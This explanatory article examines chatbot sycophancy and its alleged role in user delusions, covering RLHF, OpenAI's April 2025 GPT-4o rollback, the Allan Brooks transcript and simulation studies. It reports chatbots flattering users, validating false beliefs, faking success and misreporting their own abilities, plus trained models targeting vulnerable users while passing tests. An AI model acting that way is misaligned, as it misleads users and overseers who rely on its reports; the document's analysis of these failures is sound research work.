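# Does chatbot sycophancy cause delusion and self-harm? The argument from AI safety researchers

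## How training makes a chatbot agreeable, and what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025

In AI research, sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate or harms the user's interests. A sycophantic chatbot praises a weak business plan, or drops a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. Researchers have had tests for this behaviour since 2022. It became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable.

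Some AI safety researchers argue that sycophancy has done serious harm. In their account, companies train chatbots on signs of user approval or engagement, which makes the models sycophantic. The models then reinforce false or dangerous ideas that users bring to them, and some of those users suffer delusions or harm themselves. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

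The causal chain has two versions, which differ in their first step. One starts with approval optimisation, which is training or selecting a model for answers that users rate highly. The other starts with engagement optimisation, which is training or selecting a model so that users return more often or stay longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over two decades, expressed the second version in a New York Times interview that Longreads (2025) excerpted. He said that to a corporation, a human slowly going insane "looks like an additional monthly user".

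### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers first adjust its parameters until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of writing (pretraining), and then train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually follows. In its standard form it has three steps:

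1. People read a prompt with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second network, the preference model, to predict those choices. This network gives every answer a score $r$, and the usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
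3. The chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

This procedure rewards accuracy only if raters recognise accurate answers and prefer them. If raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, it rewards agreement too. So the first link of the chain depends on what raters prefer, which is an empirical question.

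### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of sycophancy in existing training data, after first showing that the behaviour was general. Five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gave warmer feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it. When a user doubted a correct answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

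For the cause, they sampled 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature in people's choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, making it about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. But raters also favored truthfulness, and no single feature changed the probability that a response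 was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

A chatbot cannot both agree with a user who is wrong and tell the truth, so Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive sycophantic answers with corrections. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, they were probably better judges than people who did.

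Optimizing answers to score well with such a preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 sampled answers, the model deferred less to users' wrong answers and repeated fewer of their mistakes. The model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must contribute to it.

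Research at Meta has since further weakened the simple account of how training makes chatbots agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three preference datasets, separating warranted from inappropriate agreement. In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was more validating than its rival in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right.

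The datasets differ most when users make invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement does damage. The gap in these cases was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in hh-rlhf and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits a suggestion by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. The fit is imperfect, because hh-rlhf has the largest gap overall even though its crowdworkers only played the part of users. Still, a company that trains on its own users' ratings uses the arrangement Schulman warned about.

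### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested that arrangement in simulation about five months before the GPT-4o update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round, an algorithm adjusted the model to make conversations that got a thumbs-up more likely and those that got a thumbs-down less likely, and the process was repeated with the revised model. The 128,000 opening prompts covered therapy-like talk, travel bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and politics.

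Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users who wanted to abuse drugs, steal or commit violence. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because they gave poor ratings when they heard of an error. It left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and endorsed political views, however extreme.

In these first runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-like talk, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users who would reward harmful validation. The model learned to identify these users from cues about their character and encourage their harmful plans, while it treated the other 98% properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training mix, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting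 but improved the benchmark scores. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations in the booking setting stopped the lies about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling.

The 2% result matters to the wider argument because a model can look safe on average and still be dangerous to a few people. The result doesn't show how often this happens in a real product. The users were simulated, training mainly rewarded their approval, and conversations lasted one or two turns. When the team tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not grow significantly. Conversations in reported cases of delusion are far longer.

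### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out its GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT told a user who had decided to come off medication that it was "proud". Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began rolling back fully to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

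OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, it acknowledged that the model had not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's training combines several scores, called reward signals, to decide which answers to reinforce. These scores reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's rules for model behaviour, and pleasing to users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal,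 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points above the frank one. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the frank answer wins by one point. At equal weights, the flattering answer wins by half a point and training reinforces it, even though both signals still give the same scores. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

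It is also unclear how new this use of thumbs feedback was. The developer Simon Willison (2025) took the May post to mean that OpenAI had apparently never used thumbs data in this way before. But in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The new part may have been a separate reward signal with its own weight.

OpenAI said it had seen memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, worsen sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes a broad effect more plausible. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, described another link between memory and sycophancy. According to The Decoder, he wrote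 that users had reacted angrily to candid remarks in their profiles, such as one about narcissistic tendencies, and that "extreme sycophancy RLHF" followed. OpenAI did not mention this in its posts, and Parakhin's remarks are weak evidence of a deliberate policy.

The system prompt may also have played a part. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the fix. The earlier version told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

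### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's rules for its models, set out in a document called the Model Spec, already forbade sycophancy. Fortune quoted the line "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Yet none of the company's checks before launch measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had internal research on emotional reliance but had not made it part of the launch process.

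The A/B tests gave a small share of users the new model and compared models on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training has pushed a model towards whatever earns a thumbs-up, it will score better on a test that counts thumbs-ups, so these tests were very unlikely to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI also has people try out each model by hand, and some of them said the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It also wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a different account. Three of those employees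 said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the model's sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post suggests.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its process. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates. In its first post, it had promised to offer more personalisation and to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is a better target than a click but is still a form of approval.

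### What the rollback fixed

The withdrawn version was fully available for only a few days, too short a time to account for most of the reported harm. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's leaders had been receiving emails since March from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. That version remained the default while ChatGPT, over the spring and summer, persuaded users such as the Toronto recruiter Allan Brooks that they had made great discoveries. If sycophancy caused these cases, other versions of GPT-4o must also have been sycophantic, and OpenAI has published much less about how it trained those.

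Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, doubted that the problem was solved. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, sjadler (2025), he criticised the company for having no sycophancy tests and ran his own on the restored ChatGPT. In a summary on his newsletter, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that "we're a long way from making AI behave". A few days earlier he had told Goldman that a developer who trains a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious. Simulations by Williams and colleagues had already produced something similar, a model that passed the standard tests but still encouraged its most easily influenced users. A year later, in figures that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic still found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance.

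### Approval or engagement

OpenAI's own account describes a reward that trained the model to get users' approval. Critics often call the training "engagement-driven", but a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, not how long they stayed or whether they came back.

Engagement plays a role at the next stage, when the company chooses which model to release. OpenAI listed usage patterns among its A/B measures. The Times reported that by April 2025 the team that ran ChatGPT treated the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. Of the many candidate updates engineers had built, one that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing a model partly for its return rate is engagement optimisation, even if no training step rewarded return visits. Because HH led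 on both measures, the employees' account doesn't show which one led OpenAI to choose it. Choosing among candidates also shapes a model much less than training does, though the effect adds up if a company chooses this way at every update.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often a fair inference, and the measure is return visits, not hours of use. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the Times investigation shows that the company trained GPT-4o to lengthen conversations. A member of the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going, but a model can learn that habit just from users giving a thumbs-up to answers that end with an offer of more.

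Commercial pressure continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A count of daily users does not show what the company rewards in training. Someone who looks up a recipe each morning and someone who spends eight hours a day on a theory that the chatbot keeps calling brilliant each count as one daily user.

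## The case that agreement drives delusion: the Allan Brooks transcript and a formal model

Researchers who blame sycophancy for delusions rely heavily on the case of Allan Brooks, because he kept and shared the whole conversation. Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living outside Toronto, had no known history of mental illness. Over 21 days in May 2025, he spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. This is a typical delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's statements and the user grows more confident in a false belief. The main account is a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. They worked from the transcript, which contains about 90,000 words by Brooks and more than a million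 by ChatGPT.

### Three weeks in May

Brooks had used chatbots for a couple of years, mostly for things like recipes and advice during his divorce. On 6 May his eight-year-old son showed him a video about the digits of pi, and he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. The conversation drifted into physics. When Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed two-dimensional, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and now a director at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed the transcript and saw this as the point where ChatGPT's answers, which had been fairly plain and accurate, became flattering.

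Eight hours after his first question, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed famous people who had no degrees. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times over the three weeks, and each time ChatGPT reassured him.

ChatGPT wrote programs to break the encryption that protects payments, and when they made little progress it reported success anyway. It urged Brooks to warn the authorities and drafted his messages to security experts and government agencies. Hardly anyone replied, and ChatGPT attributed this to the seriousness of his findings. Brooks skipped meals, stayed up late and smoked more cannabis than usual. The mathematician Terence Tao reviewed the formulas and programs for the Times and was not persuaded.

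Near the end of the month Brooks described the theory to Google's chatbot Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. Brooks confronted ChatGPT, which conceded the point after a long exchange, and he stopped believing in the theory.

This ending is the best evidence in the transcript that agreement mattered. ChatGPT's reassurance had kept Brooks believing through dozens of doubts, and one clear disagreement from Gemini helped end the belief. But by then the experts' silence was troubling him, and he had just asked ChatGPT again whether it was all a hallucination. He might have dismissed the same answer from Gemini two weeks earlier.

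Gemini had corrected Brooks when he presented the entire theory in a first message, but not simply because it was more candid than ChatGPT. The reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation, always fewer than 20 messages, and asked for the next reply. Wherever the excerpt ended, both models responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming the breakthroughs.

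Toner called chatbots "improv machines" that use the history of a conversation to work out what should come next. By the second week that history was a story about an earth-shattering discovery, and advice to get some sleep would have fitted it badly. She also blamed training on users' ratings, since people like to hear that they are great. The two explanations are compatible, but under the first, a model that has learned to predict text might continue a story of genius even if nobody had trained it for approval.

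Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the chatbot's cliffhangers might come from thrillers and film scripts in its training data, or from OpenAI optimising for engagement. Andrea Vallone, a safety research lead at OpenAI, told the reporters that the company optimises for retention, meaning it wants people to come back regularly but not to use ChatGPT for hours.

Clinicians disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks says he had smoked for decades without psychological problems. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

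### What Adler measured

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had doubted in May that ChatGPT was fixed, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis in October 2025. Part of it tested whether OpenAI could have noticed the problem with tools it already had. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released classifiers, which label messages automatically, to study emotional well-being in ChatGPT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Adler applied some of them to a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in the sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness.

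These percentages are hard to interpret because Adler had no comparison conversations. If ChatGPT agreed this often with almost everyone, the classifiers would flag many harmless chats, and agreement alone could not explain why Brooks came to harm. If the usual rate were 20%, the result would be striking. The figures also don't show whether the chatbot's agreement made Brooks more certain or his growing certainty gave the chatbot more to agree with. OpenAI has the ordinary conversations that could provide a comparison. Adler has called for companies to disclose more, but he warned in a post quoted by Santa Clara University that they are more inclined to publish what makes them look good.

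After the delusion had broken, Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation. In the excerpt from Adler's post in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the matter internally, then claimed that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had triggered another one manually. Hours later it reported that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT could not request such a review and, as Futurism adds, could not know whether an automatic system had flagged anything. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the claims were convincing enough to make him ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained this ability, and the company confirmed that it had not.

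False claims about a product's abilities are a different fault from agreement. Here they were what a distressed man wanted to hear, so sycophancy may have contributed. But they would also have misled a user with no delusion, and a company could fix this fault without making its chatbot less agreeable.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. After some automated messages, he received a reply explaining how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, support sent a generic message about hallucinations and suggested a thumbs-down for bad answers. He eventually heard from an agent who, according to DT Next, acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

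Adler recommends that companies make chatbots answer truthfully about their own abilities, give support teams enough staff, and run classifiers like these on live conversations to find users at risk. Adler also recommends that they search their logs by concept instead of keyword and encourage users to start new chats more often. Most of these measures would detect or contain a spiral without making the model less sycophantic. Starting a new chat would remove the accumulated story that Toner described, but only partly if ChatGPT's memory carries it over, as she thinks it does.

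OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler told Nolan that the causes were a complicated mix of product design, the models' tendencies, how some people interact with AI and the support companies provide, so he does not blame agreement alone.

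### The spiral began after the rollback

An obvious objection to using Brooks as evidence about the April 2025 GPT-4o update is that OpenAI had withdrawn it about a week before he asked about pi on 6 May, a date *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) also gives. By then ChatGPT was using an older version, which OpenAI described as having "more balanced behavior".

The objection is correct, so if sycophancy was to blame, it was GPT-4o's ordinary sycophancy. There are good reasons to think this was bad enough. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* called the restored version only "less sycophantic". Kashmir Hill went further in a podcast interview quoted in StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*. She said OpenAI knew the previous version was too sycophantic and left it in place, probably without realising how badly it affected users. Adler told Goldman (2025) in May that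 nobody could fully solve such problems yet, because they are a side effect of the way companies train models to be helpful.

A case from before the rollback is also evidence against blaming the update. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe in April that he had contacted a conscious entity inside ChatGPT and later that OpenAI had killed it. Police shot him dead on 25 April, one day after the update began rolling out, so his beliefs had probably formed under an earlier version.

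Brooks blames changes to ChatGPT, and not only the April update. He sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, and *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* (Mach, 2025) reports that he blames various changes made in recent years. His *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes ChatGPT as a useful tool for nearly two years until, "without warning, the product changed". The Tech Justice Law Project, which publishes the court papers, says the suit became part of a larger consolidated proceeding in February 2026.

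These are allegations, and they leave out a change in what Brooks discussed with the chatbot. He had been asking what to cook and whether shepherd's pie would kill his dog, but in May he began proposing theories of physics. An agreeable chatbot does little damage when the question is about dinner, so the same model could have been harmless to him for months and become dangerous when he changed the subject.

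Blaming GPT-4o's normal behaviour instead of one bad update makes the claim broader and harder to test. The claim is then true only if an everyday amount of agreement can make a sensible person certain of something false.

### A model of a user and an agreeable chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined that possibility in a computer simulation. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether some statement is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation it is true, and she starts out 50% confident. Each round of conversation has four steps:

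1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the false belief with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent the report. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
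4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the false belief at some point, and called this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral.

The effect of a single reply is easy to calculate from these parameters. (The figures in this calculation are worked out here by hand and are not simulation results.) A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. When a reply supports the false belief, she multiplies the odds in its favour by

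$$\frac{3/5}{2/5} = 1.5$$

and when a reply supports the truth, she divides them by 1.5. Confidence of 50% means odds of 1, and confidence of 99% means odds of 99. Since $1.5^{11} \approx 86$ and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$, she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more replies for the false belief than against it. An impartial chatbot supports the false belief in only 40% of its replies, and a lead of 12 then arises in fewer than one conversation in a hundred.

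Sycophancy makes the replies depend on what she already believes. Let $q$ be her confidence in the false belief and set $\pi$ to 0.5. The share of replies that support the false belief is then $0.5q + 0.5 \times 0.4$, which exceeds one half when $q$ exceeds 60%. Two unlucky replies at the start raise her confidence to 69%. From there, most replies push her further from the truth, even though the chatbot isn't trying to persuade her of anything.

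A chatbot that never states a falsehood can have a similar effect. When she voices the false belief, a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot replies with a true fact that supports it, if one is available. One is available unless both pieces of evidence support the truth, so the false belief gets support with probability $1 - (3/5)^2 = 64\%$, against 40% for an impartial chatbot. When she voices the true belief, the chatbot favours facts that support the truth, and the false belief gets support only 16% of the time. Once she is more than about 71% confident in the false belief, a reply is more likely to support it than the true one, and three unlucky replies at the start would take her past that level.

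The simulations support this for naive users. Chandra and colleagues also tested informed users, who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate $\pi$ as they go along.

| User | Chatbot | Share of conversations that reach 99% confidence in the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | May invent evidence | Near zero at $\pi = 0$, rising to 50% at $\pi = 1$; clearly above the impartial chatbot from $\pi = 0.1$ |
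| Naive | Reports only true facts | Lower, but still rises with $\pi$ and is clearly above the impartial chatbot from $\pi = 0.1$ |
| Informed | May invent evidence | Much lower; clearly above the impartial chatbot for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5, then declines from about 0.6 |
| Informed | Reports only true facts | Lower than for naive users, but rises with $\pi$ and is clearly above the impartial chatbot from $\pi = 0.2$ |

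Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of what the user has said. It misled naive users too, but significantly less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of $\pi$ above zero. In the simulation, agreement therefore does harm beyond that caused by false information.

For real chatbots, they cite a rough estimate of $\pi$ between 50% and 70%. If that is roughly right, ordinary sycophancy is well within the range that misleads naive users and close to the level at which informed users start to notice. Extreme flattery is easy to spot, but a chatbot that is sometimes informative earns some trust, and selective use of true facts is harder to detect than invention. Brooks eventually suspected that ChatGPT was flattering him but carried on.

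The paper's title makes the result for naive users sound more surprising than it is, because these users reason perfectly but from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. Informed users, who know it may be sycophantic, are a harder test of the claim, and for them the increase in delusion over an impartial chatbot can be small. Chandra and colleagues answer that even a very slight increase is dangerous in a product with hundreds of millions of users, which is fair if real users resemble the simulated ones.

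Nobody has shown that they do. The study had no human subjects, and Chandra and colleagues chose the parameters arbitrarily, though they report that the overall pattern does not depend strongly on these choices. Sycophancy causes false certainty in the simulation, which contains only a user, a chatbot and some evidence. The simulation also covers only belief. Chandra and colleagues point out that real cases involve other symptoms, such as withdrawal from friends, and the simulation does not model self-harm.

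The model also fits the Brooks transcript less well than it first appears. The simulated user starts undecided, but few people would see a 50% chance that they have overturned mathematics. A user who gave the idea a 1% chance would need 23 more confirming replies than disconfirming ones to reach 99%. She would also voice the idea so rarely that a sycophantic chatbot would confirm the truth in nearly every round. So the model explains how someone who already leans toward a false belief becomes certain of it, but not how they come to lean that way. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT supplied much of the story itself, including the surveillance and the levitation machine.

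Brooks's reality checks are even harder to reconcile with the model. The simulated chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, so a user who expresses doubt gets evidence for it and moves back towards the truth. Brooks raised doubts more than 50 times, and ChatGPT argued him out of them. It was still sycophantic in the ordinary sense, since it flattered him at the expense of accuracy. But its behaviour looks more like Toner's improviser keeping a story going than like agreement with his last message.

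## Other explanations: apparent consciousness, misaligned models and vulnerable users

Agreement does not fully explain the Brooks transcript, because ChatGPT also argued with Brooks whenever he doubted his theory. Other writers blame the way chatbots imitate conscious beings, developers' weak control over what their models learn, or users' own vulnerability. Any of these could replace sycophancy as an explanation or add to it.

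### Seemingly conscious AI

Mustafa Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, which makes the chatbot Copilot, and is not an alignment researcher. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), he wrote that he was increasingly concerned about "psychosis risk" and did not expect it to affect only people already at risk of mental illness.

By seemingly conscious AI he means a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness and therefore appears conscious. He imagines it as empty inside, like the "philosophical zombie" of philosophy, which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. A developer would have to combine eight abilities to build one:

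- fluent and persuasive language
- an empathetic personality
- a long, accurate memory of past conversations
- claims of subjective experience, which the system could assemble from its remembered statements and preferences
- a sense of self
- apparent motivations of its own, such as curiosity
- the ability to set goals and plan
- autonomy, including the use of tools with few approvals

Suleyman thought developers could build AI that seems conscious using existing technology and some that would mature by about 2028, but only if somebody deliberately engineered it. He saw "zero evidence" that the AI of 2025 was conscious. He worried most that many people would believe in the illusion strongly enough to campaign for AI rights, AI citizenship and model welfare, the idea that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems. He called work on model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", partly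 because he expected it to make delusions worse.

He therefore advises companies not to claim or hint that their AI is conscious. He says a chatbot should present itself only as an AI, and should not claim to feel jealousy or shame, to suffer, or to want to live independently. Developers should also build in moments that break the illusion, and the law should perhaps require them.

The essay never mentions sycophancy, and Suleyman does not discuss training on users' ratings. He comes closest when he writes that a chatbot that remembers a user could become a source of "plausible validation" and that people might start to seek its approval. That gives a reason why users would want validation, but doesn't explain why models give so much of it. So the essay is not evidence against the sycophancy account, though people sometimes discuss the two together because both concern "AI psychosis".

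Some reported delusions fit Suleyman's account. Alex Taylor, whom police shot in April 2025, believed he had found a conscious entity inside ChatGPT. But ChatGPT then had only the first few abilities on the list, and nobody had set out to make it seem conscious, so the illusion probably takes much less engineering than Suleyman supposed. Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, so apparent consciousness can explain it only indirectly, for example by making him trust ChatGPT more.

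There is little evidence for that indirect route. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming that used a general-knowledge task. How much people changed their beliefs depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on how conscious they thought it was. This is some evidence against Suleyman's view, although changing an answer in a quiz is very different from developing a delusion.

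People who take AI welfare seriously reply that Suleyman is too sure about consciousness. A guest on a podcast hosted by Rodriguez, speaking generally rather than about Suleyman, argued that training models to predict text doesn't rule out their being conscious, since evolution selected humans for reproduction and consciousness came along the way. Suleyman himself notes that one survey lists 22 theories of consciousness and that the science of detecting it in machines is in its infancy. If nobody knows what the evidence would look like, we can conclude little from its absence. His design advice would make consciousness harder to detect, since a model trained to deny having feelings will deny them whether or not it has any.

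This dispute matters less for delusion than it might seem, because a person can believe that a chatbot is conscious without being ill, whether or not the belief is true. Brooks's mathematics would also be worthless even if ChatGPT were conscious.

In 2026 Suleyman turned his criticism on Anthropic, which acknowledges in its guiding document for Claude that it is uncertain whether the model has well-being. He called this approach "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*. He also warned that such training could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In November he argued against building conscious AI because it could compete with humans for resources (Twin Cities News Talk, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development*). But he also said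 he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence of consciousness (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). In December he still insisted that models were not conscious (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). Loss of control and competition for resources are different dangers from a user losing touch with reality.

### Can a chatbot be warm without agreeing?

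Suleyman's account and the sycophancy account are harder to tell apart if a humanlike manner affects accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this for one ability on his list, the empathetic personality, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. The figures below come from the final version, published in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

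They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies as a close friend might have put them, without changing the facts. Then they made warm versions of five models, including GPT-4o, by training them to imitate the rewritten replies. This training used no ratings or reward signal. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

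The warm models were wrong more often, by 7.4 percentage points on plain questions and 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and says they are right.

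Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so retraining on a new style did not in itself cause the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. Telling a model in its system prompt to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

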